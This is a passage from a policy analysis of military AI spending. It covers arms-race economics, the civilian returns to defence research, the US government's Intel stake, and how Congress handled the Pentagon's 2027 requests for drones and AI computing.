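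One can add this to the contest by treating each state's share as its chance of winning the whole prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that dividing the prize and competing for all of it give the same results if people are indifferent to risk. Suppose the loser also suffers damage worth 20. The difference between winning and losing is now 60, so each state spends 15, and this time it's right to do so. A state that spent only 10 against a rival's 15 would end up with 94 on average, compared with 95 if it matched the rival. If the damage were 100, each state would spend 35, and a state that disarmed alone would have nothing left. Most people are not indifferent to the risk of conquest, and many would pay much more to reduce it.

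Fear of defeat thus leads to the same spending, 15, as a wish to see the rival lose. An outsider who saw only the budgets couldn't tell which motive was behind them.

Arms might also prevent a war altogether, a possibility the contest leaves out. Imagine that two unarmed states face some chance of a war that would cost each of them 50, and that they could rule it out by spending 10 each on arms. The arms are worth buying if the chance of war without them is more than 20%. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, cite an estimate that economies struck by war lose 13% of GDP on average over ten years, compared with similar countries at peace, and another that Iraq has lost at least 67% of its potential welfare to conflict. By comparison, world military spending in 2023 was about 2.3% of world GDP.

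Skaperdas and Vaidya also offer a warning for strong states. They cite an estimate that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States between $4 trillion and $6 trillion, or 25% to 40% of a year's GDP at the time. The United States had far more military power than either country, and it could fight those wars partly because it had already bought that power.

Arming to deter a rival can also make a state more willing to attack. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The more a state spends on deterring its neighbour, the less valuable peace is to it and the less it has to lose by attacking. The neighbour then needs more arms to deter it. This can happen even when neither side misunderstands the other, so it is harder to fix than the ordinary security dilemma, because clearing up misunderstandings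 would not lower the cost of deterrence.

### Shields, spin-offs and other complications

Some arms mainly protect. The interceptors in the Pentagon's counter-drone request, for example, take nothing from a neighbour when they guard an airbase, but in the contest formula they still count as a loss to the neighbour. Jervis thinks that states can cooperate more easily when defending is easier than attacking, because it is less risky to wait and see what others do. But he also warns that a state that can no longer be hurt is in a position to exploit others. A country with perfect drone defences could send its own drones over the border with little fear of retaliation.

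Researchers disagree about whether offensive advantage is generally bad. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) extends Fearon's model and argues that, under certain conditions, a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes. Officials therefore can't assume that a system labeled "defensive" will leave citizens on both sides better off.

The civilian uses of military AI may not reduce this loss. Suppose that a fifth of what a state spends on military AI comes back to its citizens as useful technology. This makes arms cheaper in effect, so governments that take it into account buy more of them. Each spends 12.5 and gets 2.5 back, and its citizens end up with 110, exactly as before, because the extra competition in arms uses up the benefit. If the governments had ignored the civilian benefit and kept spending 10, their citizens would have had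 112. Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge that the internet and computers have roots in military research, but ask why a government that wants civilian technology shouldn't pay for it directly.

The rule for dividing the prize is another weak point. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), Hirshleifer suggested that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio. Under a ratio rule, an unarmed state implausibly loses everything to a rival with a single rifle, while under a difference rule it loses only a little. If the difference has a weak enough effect, neither state gains by arming, and both keep their 120.

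For example, if Hirshleifer's formula is set to give an unarmed state about 38% of the prize against a rival that spends 10, the rival ends up with roughly 115, less than if it had spent nothing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate from real conflicts which rule is right. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the numbers.

Peace without arms may also be possible if war would destroy enough of what the two sides are fighting over. In *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) study the choice between such a peace and open war when the two sides interact only once.

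Finally, these payoffs measure only money, but citizens' welfare also includes liberty. Jervis mentions that after the Napoleonic Wars liberal statesmen feared that large armies would lead to despotism. A government that buys software to find foreign spies and then keeps using it on its own residents may spend hardly any more, and the table wouldn't show the residents' loss of liberty.

### Is national power a condition of welfare?

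Many officials would say that this framing takes security for granted. Schools, wages and elections all depend on a state that can protect them, so power comes first. A country can't wait until it is invaded to become strong, and it can't rely on its rivals' present good intentions, because leaders change faster than arsenals. British leaders in the 1930s knew that arming could frighten a peaceful neighbour. Jervis says this made them more likely to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and that the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe".

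The contest model can even support the pursuit of dominance. Suppose that better technology makes each unit of state 1's arms three times as effective as state 2's. State 2 has less chance of winning, so it spends less, and state 1 can spend less too. Both spend 7.5. State 1 wins three-quarters of the prize, and its citizens have 122.5, more than the 120 they would have had if neither state had armed. State 2's citizens have 102.5. On these numbers, a government that cared only about its own citizens would want a large technological lead.

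This argument is correct only if the lead lasts. If the technology costs 5 and only state 1 buys it, state 1's citizens have 117.5. State 2 then does better by buying it too, because that raises its citizens from 102.5 to 105. Once both states have the technology, neither has an advantage, and the citizens of each have 105, down from 110 before the race began. The main question is therefore how long a lead in AI lasts. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models suggests that its officials expect a lead to be short.

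Advocates of speed might reply that a brief lead is enough if it allows a state to do something rivals can't undo. Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". They disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and someone who holds the supporters' view about AI will reject most of the reassuring results above.

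The danger of waiting differs from country to country. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and had to react early, sometimes by threatening or harming others. The United States today, with oceans on two sides and a nuclear arsenal, looks more like Britain, while Taiwan and Estonia look more like Austria. The argument that citizens' welfare depends on national power is strongest for states that a neighbour could overrun, and those states don't have the largest AI budgets.

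Even a country in real danger may need much less power to be safe than the most it can get. Once it has enough, more arms add little safety and give the rival another reason to arm. Nobody knows exactly how much is enough, and Jervis says it is hard to decide how much security a state should seek. He gives the example of France in the 1920s, which was more cautious than Britain, keeping a larger army and moving quickly against German assertiveness. He thinks this caution may have led to greater hostility.

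A government's behaviour gives some clues to its aims. One that wants safety should welcome strength in its friends, as Britain and France each welcomed the other's rearmament against Hitler. It may even want its rival to be less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union built missiles that could survive an attack, since it would then have less reason to panic. A requester with a high λ would be unlikely to agree. Objecting to a rival's progress in cancer research or flood warnings would also suggest a high λ, unless the requester could show how that progress made an attack more likely.

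### Why might an agency want power for its own sake?

A requester who counts only part of the cost will buy too much even if he doesn't dislike the rival. Suppose an agency treats each unit of spending as if it cost two-thirds of a unit, because taxpayers provide the money and the agency couldn't have spent it on hospitals anyway. It will spend 15, the same amount as if it had λ = 0.5.

Part of the reason is the agency's mandate. The staff of an agency set up to field autonomous drones would be neglecting their duty if they spent their time asking whether the country needed fewer drones. Mandates also tend to grow. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he discovered a new area that Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India. "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India," he said, and he didn't know how far the General Staff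 would take them.

Budgets create the same pressure, because a larger programme brings an agency more staff and influence and benefits its contractors. Jervis notes that cooperation becomes especially hard when pressure from a military-industrial complex (the armed forces and the firms that supply them) makes arms attractive in themselves. He expects cooperation to be easier when urgent needs at home compete for the money. A state then behaves as though it were less vulnerable, because somebody in the government has to give up something else to pay for the weapons.

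Career concerns probably also push officials toward buying more, though this is an inference from incentives, not something Jervis measured. An official who orders too few drones before a war will have to explain himself to an inquiry, but if he orders too many and peace lasts, he can say the drones kept the peace and nobody can prove him wrong. Hegseth's warnings against slowness add to this pressure by making delay the mistake that gets people into trouble.

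These pressures don't make everyone in the military favor endless arming. Jervis cites a 1970s survey in which 36% of American military officers considered the Soviet Union's motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviets wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

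## What do citizens get back from AI bought for military and industrial rivalry?

In one version of the contest between two states, a fifth of military AI spending came back to citizens as useful technology. That fraction was invented, and the real one is hard to estimate. Economists have measured parts of it for older technologies, but there is very little comparable evidence for AI.

Citizens might get four things back. Officials mostly promise security, which is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the attacks a drone fleet deterred. Military work can also lead to civilian technology, and government orders bring jobs and income. Finally, the state may use what it bought for public services, for instance if a veterans' hospital runs software on computers the Pentagon paid for.

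Counting every job on an AI contract as a gain can overstate the benefit, because some of the people hired already had work. Suppose a drone company pays $200,000 a year to an engineer who was earning $180,000 at a firm that makes medical scanners. The company can announce a new $200,000 job, but her income has risen by only $20,000 and the scanner firm has lost an engineer. If she had been out of work, most of the $200,000 would be a real gain. AI engineers are seldom out of work for long, so AI contracts probably create less new income per dollar than orders for a shipyard in a depressed town.

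The scanner she no longer designs is part of the drone's opportunity cost, meaning everything people give up to get it, including tax money. If chipmakers can't quickly increase production, universities and hospitals won't get the processors in the Pentagon's $46 billion request, and other buyers will pay more for the rest. New data centres also need electricity, and whether their neighbours' bills go up depends on who pays for the extra power plants and lines. Researchers may be the hardest to replace, because training them takes years.

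The Department of War's budget request includes an alternative use for the money. The department also asked for $29.9 billion to repair military buildings, about two-thirds of its request for AI computing. It said this would deal with every barracks in poor or failing condition, and the benefit to the people living in them would be obvious.

### Does military research make civilians richer?

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on technologies such as radar. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions the office funded to study what happened afterwards in the places and fields that received the money. They found that the wartime research gave rise to technology clusters (local concentrations of firms and specialists) across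 the country. High-tech entrepreneurship and employment also grew. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because clusters attract more of the people and firms that made them successful.

Comparing places can't easily show how much the whole country gained, since a cluster may grow partly by drawing engineers away from other towns. The war was also unusual because the government was building up a research system that had been much smaller, and it released many of the results afterward. A similar sum spent today would go into an established system, and much of the work might stay secret.

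*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines whether, in more ordinary times, public money for research leads companies to spend more of their own or replaces it. Simple correlations are misleading because governments may favour industries that are already growing. The study instead uses predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and threats than on how an industry is doing. For example, when a country's military research budget rises, its aerospace industry can expect a lot of the money and its food industry almost none.

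The data covered industries in OECD countries, most of which are rich, and individual French firms. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10% for these reasons, companies increased their own research by about 5% to 6%, and productivity also rose. Companies in the same industry abroad did more research too, which is good for people in those countries but a problem for officials who funded the work to get ahead of them.

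These results are evidence against the fear that military research merely displaces private research. They don't quite establish that the research itself produced the benefits, because a military build-up also brings orders for finished equipment, and companies may invest to win those orders.

### What could the same money do elsewhere?

Even if military research benefits civilians, other research might benefit them more. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to measure both benefits. They reviewed all the major changes Congress had made since the Second World War to research funding at five agencies, including the Pentagon, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They kept the changes that were mostly unexpected and had no obvious link to the state of the economy, then tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each one.

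Increases in nondefence research raised productivity, but only after a long delay, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. The returns were very high, and one can roughly reproduce them from three numbers:

- A 1% increase in the stock of nondefence research eventually raises business output by about 0.06%.
- That stock has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so increasing it by 1% costs about 0.039% of GDP.
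- Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so an extra dollar of research adds roughly $1.50 to output each year.

The full estimates range from 140% to 210%. Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that the United States has spent far too little on nondefence research. They credit this research with at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

Their estimates for defence research varied too much to support a conclusion. Private companies spent more on research after a rise in defence funding, as Moretti and colleagues would expect, but the increase later reversed. Secrecy may stop military discoveries from spreading, and defence money goes more into developing and improving products than into basic research. The benefits might also take longer than 15 years to appear. The inconclusive result gives a legislator little reason to count on civilian benefits when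 approving a weapon, although it doesn't show that the return is zero.

If Congress moved the $2.4 billion for the Pentagon's classified AI line into nondefence research, and the money earned the past average return of about $1.50 on the dollar, the economy would be producing about $3.6 billion more each year after a decade or so. New spending may well earn less than that average, and the estimate leaves out any security the classified line would buy. Even so, the line would have to provide a lot of security to be worth more.

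Congress has sometimes made the opposite choice. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025), the same economists show that when the government recently cut its deficits, most of the research cuts fell on defence. They warn that cutting nondefence research next time could damage growth more.

Their nondefence figures give some reason to doubt that rivalry itself is the problem. NASA received more of the extra money than any other nondefence agency, and much of its money in the 1960s paid for a race to the moon against the Soviet Union. Politicians who wanted to beat a rival were therefore partly responsible for research with large returns at home. Whether other people can learn from the research may matter more to the public than the motive for it.

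### How should an agency word its request?

What citizens get back also depends on how much the buyer specifies in advance. The US Air Force takes part in Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal programme that pays small firms to develop technology. The Air Force used to specify what it wanted in great detail, for example a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need.

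*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares how the two kinds of award affected the firms that won them. Winners are probably better firms than losers to begin with, so the researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, which focuses on applicants close to the cutoff. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and the available money determined how many could win. Firms that narrowly won should be much like firms that narrowly lost, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

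The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023.

| What the firm did later | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a military contract outside SBIR | About 17% | Up 11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Raised venture capital | About 9% | Up 12 points | None |
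| Obtained a patent | About 11% | Up 8.9 points | Possibly a decrease |
| Obtained an unusually original patent | About 4% | Up 7 points | None |
| Won more SBIR awards | Not given | None | Probably an increase |

The open awards were worth only about $50,000 each, a third as much as the specified ones. A small award may matter because it lets a firm show that a large customer is interested. Howell and colleagues also cite earlier work that found firms invest more of their own money when a research contract might lead to a bigger order awarded without competition. They advise caution about the exact size of the effect on military contracts because the estimate has a wide range of uncertainty.

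The evidence suggests that a competition's wording affects the results, and not just because it attracts different firms. Firms in open competitions were more often from places like Silicon Valley and had fewer earlier defence contracts, but the results held after the researchers took account of firms' age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had first applied to a specified competition and then to an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. Specified competitions also led to more and better patents when their topics were broader.

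The Small Business Technology Council, a trade group, complained that all of the Air Force's largest follow-on awards had gone to firms that already had venture capital, although the law forbids using such investment as a criterion (SBTC, 2022). It also calculated that the Navy's programme brought in $2 of follow-on contracts per dollar, about twice the Air Force's rate. Totals like these can't separate the effect of an award from the quality of the firm. Some small firms presumably depend on the older kind of award. On the other side, Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid government adviser during the research.

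The council does have a point about venture capital, which is a bet by investors and may never benefit anyone else. Howell and colleagues' most prominent success story is Anduril, a maker of high-tech military equipment. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and it had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril's growth is a success for the Air Force, which wanted new suppliers, but it doesn't establish how much civilians benefited.

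When an agency ordering AI doesn't know what is technically possible, it should describe the problem and leave the solution open. The intelligence agency with 40,000 reports a day could ask for software that predicts which reports analysts will cite, and it would get exactly that. If it said instead that its analysts kept missing warnings from neglected countries, a firm might propose something nobody at the agency had thought of, perhaps a tool that deliberately samples unfamiliar reports.

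An agency can let firms choose the technology and still limit how it is used, for example by forbidding them to use residents' messages. The Air Force results therefore don't support the Pentagon's demand that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Letting firms propose the products also gives sellers more influence over what the state buys, so the government needs someone who can tell a useful idea from a good sales pitch.

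### When does industrial rivalry help households?

Military buying can make suppliers richer without making them more inventive. Howell and colleagues found that over recent decades the largest defence contractors merged into a few firms and their profits and assets grew substantially, while the quality of their innovation fell behind that of the private sector. These contractors received 30% to 40% of the value of defence contracts.

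The same can happen when a government supports an industry in order to beat a foreign one. Suppose it gives a chipmaker 10 to build a factory, and consider what happens in different circumstances:

- **The company would have built it anyway.** Taxpayers lose 10 and shareholders gain 10.
- **The factory makes chips cheaper.** It exists only because of the subsidy, and lower prices save households 15. They are 5 better off after paying for it.
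- **The factory takes sales from a foreign rival.** Prices stay the same, but the company earns an extra 15. The country may be 5 better off, but households are 10 worse off unless they own shares, get better-paid work or receive some of the profit through taxes.

National market share rises in both of the last two cases, so it is a poor measure of whether households have gained. If the rival's government then matches the subsidy, as rivals match each other's spending in the arms contest, the extra profit may disappear, and taxpayers in both countries will have paid for nothing.

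A better argument for paying more than the market price is that a domestic factory works like insurance. If a war or blockade cut off foreign chips, hospitals and phone networks would suffer along with the army. The Pentagon requested $18 billion for a similar reason, to stockpile critical minerals, many of which have civilian uses. Insurance can be worth buying even if disaster never comes. A sensible buyer compares the extra cost with the risk, but a government that only wants to overtake a rival has no obvious point at which to stop paying.

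The form of support affects who carries the risk. A company doesn't have to repay a grant but is supposed to repay a loan. The Pentagon's request for its Office of Strategic Capital implies an expected cost of about 10 cents per dollar lent if the office uses all its lending authority. Households gain most when the loan pays for something useful that private lenders wouldn't finance. If private lenders would have financed it, the borrower mainly gets cheaper credit. The Pentagon also offers purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a factory's output. These move the risk of weak demand from the factory's owners to taxpayers.

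Export controls cost the government's budget almost nothing, so their cost to the wider economy is easy to overlook. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival can protect citizens if it holds back the rival's weapons, and it may make chips easier for buyers at home to get. But the domestic chipmaker loses sales that could have paid for research, and its former customers have a strong reason to develop their own suppliers. Households are most likely to gain when the controls cover a narrow range of products with real military uses that the rival can't soon make or buy elsewhere. Controls that cover ordinary commercial goods, or mainly protect a domestic company from competition, are much harder to justify on welfare grounds.

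### Who gained from the government's stake in Intel?

The US government can also take shares in companies, so that taxpayers get part of any profit. Intel, which makes processors and runs chip factories, gave the government a 10% stake in return for $8.9 billion in grants that it had already won, according to court documents described by Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*.

Intel had already won the grants, so the government's stake added nothing to the money promised for factories. Taxpayers had been giving Intel $8.9 billion in the hope of more chipmaking at home. For the same money, the deal also gave them a tenth of the company, and so a share of any proceeds, at the expense of its other shareholders.

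The government has so far made a paper profit on its Intel shares. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. The grants work out at roughly $20.50 a share, and by November each share was worth about $55. That leaves a paper gain of about $15 billion, or roughly $115 for each American household, down from about $400 in June. Households receive none of this unless the government sells shares or collects dividends and then spends the money on something useful, and selling such a large holding would probably push the price down.

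Intel's other shareholders gave up part of the company in return for money Intel was already due. One of them, Richard Paisner, is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department, which arranged the deal. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that the documents come from his lawsuit. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. These shareholders have also gained from the rise in Intel's share price since the deal, though the price alone can't show how much of that rise came from the government's stake.

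What Intel does with its factories will matter more to most people than the value of the shares. Workers gain if it hires people who would otherwise have earned less. Computer buyers gain if it offers better or cheaper chips than its competitors do, and everyone gains some protection if it can keep supplying the country in a crisis. A higher share price is weak evidence of any of these gains, because shares also rise when investors think a company can charge its customers more.

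The stake also gives the government a conflict of interest. As a shareholder, it gains when Intel faces less competition and charges higher prices, which hurts citizens who buy computers. The Commerce Department also administers export controls on chips, so its decisions can affect the value of the government's investment. The Pentagon's planned National Security Investment Fund could face a similar conflict. The fund would also keep its returns, so even a very profitable investment might never lower taxes.

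### How far do older lessons apply to AI?

In the 1940s the government paid for technology that hardly anyone else would have funded. Companies now develop the leading AI models mainly for commercial customers, and the Pentagon's 30-day deadline starts only once the public has them. Government purchases therefore can't do much to bring the technology to civilians sooner, though they give the companies more revenue, some of which may go into research.

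The government has more influence on technology that it needs before anyone else does. Few civilian customers would pay for drones that can work together while an enemy jams their radios, but fire services might later use similar software in valleys where communications fail. Government data can also lead to civilian products, as seems to have happened when Chinese firms with police contracts went on to develop commercial software. In the Air Force study, open awards did more to help firms outside aerospace and defence win later military contracts. This suggests that civilian firms can adapt their products for military buyers, and they are probably well placed to sell any improvements to civilians.

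Secrecy makes it harder for civilians to benefit from military AI. None of the SBIR projects was classified, so the Air Force results provide little evidence about AI built for secret networks. Engineers on secret projects can take general skills to their next job, but they can't publish the data or explain what failed. An agency could increase the civilian benefit by classifying only the military details and leaving the general problem open, such as how to coordinate machines over a bad radio link.

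Much of the money would go to computers in any case, and computers don't last as long as knowledge. Fieldhouse and Mertens found the clearest benefits of research 8 to 15 years after Congress funded it. Most of the processors that the Pentagon wants to buy in 2027 will probably be obsolete before then. Civilians will get little from them unless civilian researchers are given time on them while they are still useful.

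## How much control does the budget give the legislature?

The Pentagon can't buy processors or drones until Congress provides the money, so legislators can stop an AI order just by not funding it. In 2026 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225.9 million for the year, asked for $54.6 billion for the next. By early December Congress had provided none of the increase, but it is less clear whether anyone there had examined the request closely and rejected it.

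### What happened to the request?

On 21 April the Pentagon sent Congress its detailed budget for 2027. It put $1 billion of DAWG's money in the base budget, which goes through the ordinary yearly bills, and left the other $53.6 billion, 98% of the total, to a reconciliation bill that didn't yet exist.

Jules Hurst, who was doing the job of comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, gave reporters three reasons for using reconciliation money, according to Breaking Defense. It gives the department "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds", meaning when it signs the contracts that commit the government to pay. It suits one-time increases. The Pentagon also tries to use it "when there's technology that's changing quickly", and DAWG was one of his two examples.

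The first and third reasons fit drones fairly well. If a design may be out of date in a year, it makes sense to wait for a better one before signing a contract. But Congress loses some control over money that the Pentagon can commit when it likes, and a technology that changes quickly seems to need a yearly review more than most. The second reason is the weakest, because a drone fleet needs trained operators and spare parts every year, and the request included $4.3 billion for such costs.

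The White House budget office had a more political reason for favoring reconciliation. According to Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails*, the office saw it as a practical way to raise spending on the president's priorities without funding Democratic ones in return.

But a bill without Democratic votes needs nearly every Republican vote, and those votes were hard to find. By early May both chambers had set up a bill for immigration enforcement and the White House ballroom, leaving defence for a possible later bill. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs a House Armed Services subcommittee, supported the defence money but was "a little worried" about getting it past some of his own party. In June two of the Senate's most senior Republican appropriators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, also doubted that such a bill would pass, as Insinna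 reported in *'Not an option'* (2026).

Meanwhile, House Armed Services, Senate Armed Services and House Appropriations each approved the $1 billion for DAWG in the Pentagon's base budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service's tracking of their bills. None of the three took up the $350 billion. In August the defence budget analyst McDougal, in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, described the result as in effect a $350 billion cut from what the administration wanted.

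The Senate Appropriations Committee published its bill last, in November, and it did something the others hadn't. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, it moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the base budget. The committee was much more generous to some programmes than to others:

| What the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation | Requested ($ billion) | Moved to the base budget in the Senate bill ($ billion) |
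|---|---|---|
| New multiyear contracts for missiles and interceptors | 43.4 | 40.6 |
| Golden Dome, a missile shield for the United States | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| Drones and defence against drones | 53.6 | 5.0 |

The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for a counter-drone task force. The committee's summary describes both sums as "additional", so DAWG would probably get about $4 billion in total. That is 7% of what the Pentagon wanted for it, but nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. The committee also spread the new drone money across the armed services instead of leaving it all with one group.

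### And the computers?

The money for AI computing has fared worse. The Congressional Research Service's table shows a request of $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal", all of it through reconciliation, and nothing from any of the three committees that had finished by the summer. For DAWG, the committees had a smaller base request they could approve, but the Pentagon had asked for no base money for the AI Arsenal. The House Appropriations Committee promises "maximum support" for applied artificial intelligence in its *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) but gives no figure.

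The Senate appropriators' bill doesn't seem to provide the $46 billion the Pentagon wanted for AI computing, which isn't among the nine priorities at the start of their summary. The three programmes in the table and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters account for about $61 billion of the $69 billion. Even if the remaining $8 billion or so all went to AI computing, it would cover less than a fifth of the request. Other parts of the budget pay for some AI, so existing programmes won't stop, but the big government-owned computing centres had no visible source of money.

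None of this was law in early December. Neither the House nor the Senate had passed its spending bill, and the Pentagon was funded by a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually funds programmes at the previous year's rate. The resolution was due to expire on 11 December. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, called reconciliation "dead" in a November report reposted on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons*. He expected a new Congress, with Democrats in charge of both chambers, to settle the budget in 2027.

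Republican leaders had reached much the same view. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". He thought any bill would have to be smaller and cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran. In August, McDougal had already described a possible $60 billion package, mainly for replacing munitions, so even the fallback had little for drones or computers.

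### The $150 billion that Congress did provide

A year earlier, in July 2025, Congress had passed a reconciliation law that gave defence about $150 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the amount at approximately $152 billion, while the Senate Appropriations Committee, in the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending act, puts it at $156.2 billion.

Most of the gap probably comes from spending on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, builds and maintains American warheads, and the law's defence section paid for some of that work, so the section's total is higher than the Pentagon's share. The labels don't fit this explanation perfectly, because the committee describes its larger figure as money for the Pentagon and the Research Service describes its smaller one as money for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense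 Appropriations* gives a third figure, $113.3 billion, which covers only the part the Pentagon counted in its 2026 budget.

How Congress gave the money matters more than a difference of a few billion. An ordinary spending act comes with a long explanatory statement that connects each sum to a line in the budget, but the 2025 law had none. It named some weapons but also gave money for broad purposes. The armed services committees wrote the defence part, not the appropriators who normally check the lines. The Pentagon then decided how to divide much of the money and told Congress afterwards, in stages. When the appropriators drew up their tables for 2026, they had to put some sums in brackets because the Pentagon hadn't yet sent a detailed plan for them. The Pentagon produced a plan for the remainder in February 2026, more than seven months after the law passed.

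The money also went out slowly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had obligated only 50% of it almost a year after Congress acted. The committee uses this delay to argue against reconciliation, and it weakens the claim that the procedure gets weapons to soldiers faster. Hurst might answer that flexibility is meant to let the Pentagon wait for a good opportunity. But the Pentagon could hardly have been short of uses for the money. After the law passed, it sent the Senate a list of unfunded priorities worth $9.5 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Senate Appropriators Steering Defense Dollars*.

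In June 2026 Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, proposed an amendment to put the 2025 money under the same conditions and oversight as ordinary appropriations. The committee rejected it by 32 votes to 27, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators approve $1T defense bill, adopt ‘War Department’ renaming*.

That vote is weaker evidence of the Republicans' opinion of oversight than it might seem, because they rejected every Democratic amendment that day, on subjects from Iran to a new battleship, and then passed the whole bill on party lines. The report accompanying the bill calls the administration's use of two separate bills to pay for missile contracts "risky and uncoordinated". Many of the members who voted against DeLauro presumably agreed with that criticism but were unwilling to join Democrats in bringing the money under legislative control.

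### How a committee gets hold of an order

The text of a spending bill gives little detail. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a single paragraph provides $56,052,343,000 for Army pay and allowances. Most of the detail is in tables that accompany the bill. These follow the Pentagon's own budget papers, which list weapons and research projects line by line. The Pentagon is expected to spend the money as the tables show.

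Committees can examine these lines closely. In 2026 the House appropriators took $10 million from one air-launched missile and $12 million from another. They also cut funding for the Army's new infantry fighting vehicle from about $547 million to $33 million because the money was "early to need", meaning that the Army wasn't ready to spend it. By comparison, the Pentagon's overview divides the $53.6 billion for drones among five headings, which average more than $10 billion each. A committee would have needed a much more detailed list to examine drone spending as closely as it examines spending on missiles.

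A committee can also attach conditions that forbid or require particular uses of the money. The House appropriators' bill stops the Pentagon from destroying surplus guns and spent brass cartridges, and a provision from the House Armed Services Committee orders the Air Force to continue a missile-warning satellite for which the Pentagon had requested no money. Legislators could attach similar conditions to AI spending, for example by funding drone swarms only if a person approves each strike.

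Requiring reports is a milder form of control. The House appropriators let the Navy have $1 billion to start buying parts for its planned battleship, but asked for one report on the ship's design and purchase and another on how the Navy would build it without delaying carriers and submarines. Such requirements make officials put their answers in writing before they ask for more money. For DAWG, a useful report might explain how often jamming cuts the drones off from their operators, and what the drones do then.

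Congress can withhold money when the Pentagon doesn't deliver required reports. Section 837 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would limit DAWG's spending and Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier defence acts required. This is the only special restriction on DAWG that the Congressional Research Service mentions, and it is meant to get the reports delivered, not to control autonomous weapons. The committee seems to have chosen DAWG's funding, like Hegseth's travel budget, because the Pentagon's leaders would not want to lose it.

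The threat has some basis. Senate appropriators called some of the Pentagon's 2026 budget documents "incomplete, inadequate, and inconsistent" with normal practice. A year later they saw "modest improvement" in how quickly the Pentagon provided details, but still added several more reporting requirements.

### Ways round the line items

An agency that wants fewer questions from Congress has reason to ask for wider budget lines. If DAWG has separate lines for sea drones and attack drones, it may have to consult the committees before moving a large sum between them, but if one line covers both, it can move the money without asking. When a line is wide enough, Congress approves little more than a total. It may have good reasons to allow this, since nobody can list in April every drone that will be worth buying the following summer.

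Moving money between budget lines is called reprogramming. The House Appropriations Committee (2025) told the Pentagon to keep following the rules from the 2008 spending bill for weapons accounts. The Pentagon can generally make small moves without prior approval, but larger ones need the committees' agreement. This control is fairly strong as long as the lines are narrow and the Pentagon respects the committees' wishes. It is weak for money that Congress never divided into lines, such as some of the 2025 money.

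Other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the Pentagon now prefers for much of its software, can leave legislators unaware of what they are funding. An agency can't use one to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. But the budget line usually describes a programme, and the agency and the company decide only later, in the agreement, what the product will do. A legislator who approved $50 million for "decision support" might learn much later that the money went to software for choosing targets. To prevent that, the committee would have to ask for the agreement's terms, or set limits on use before the agency negotiates it.

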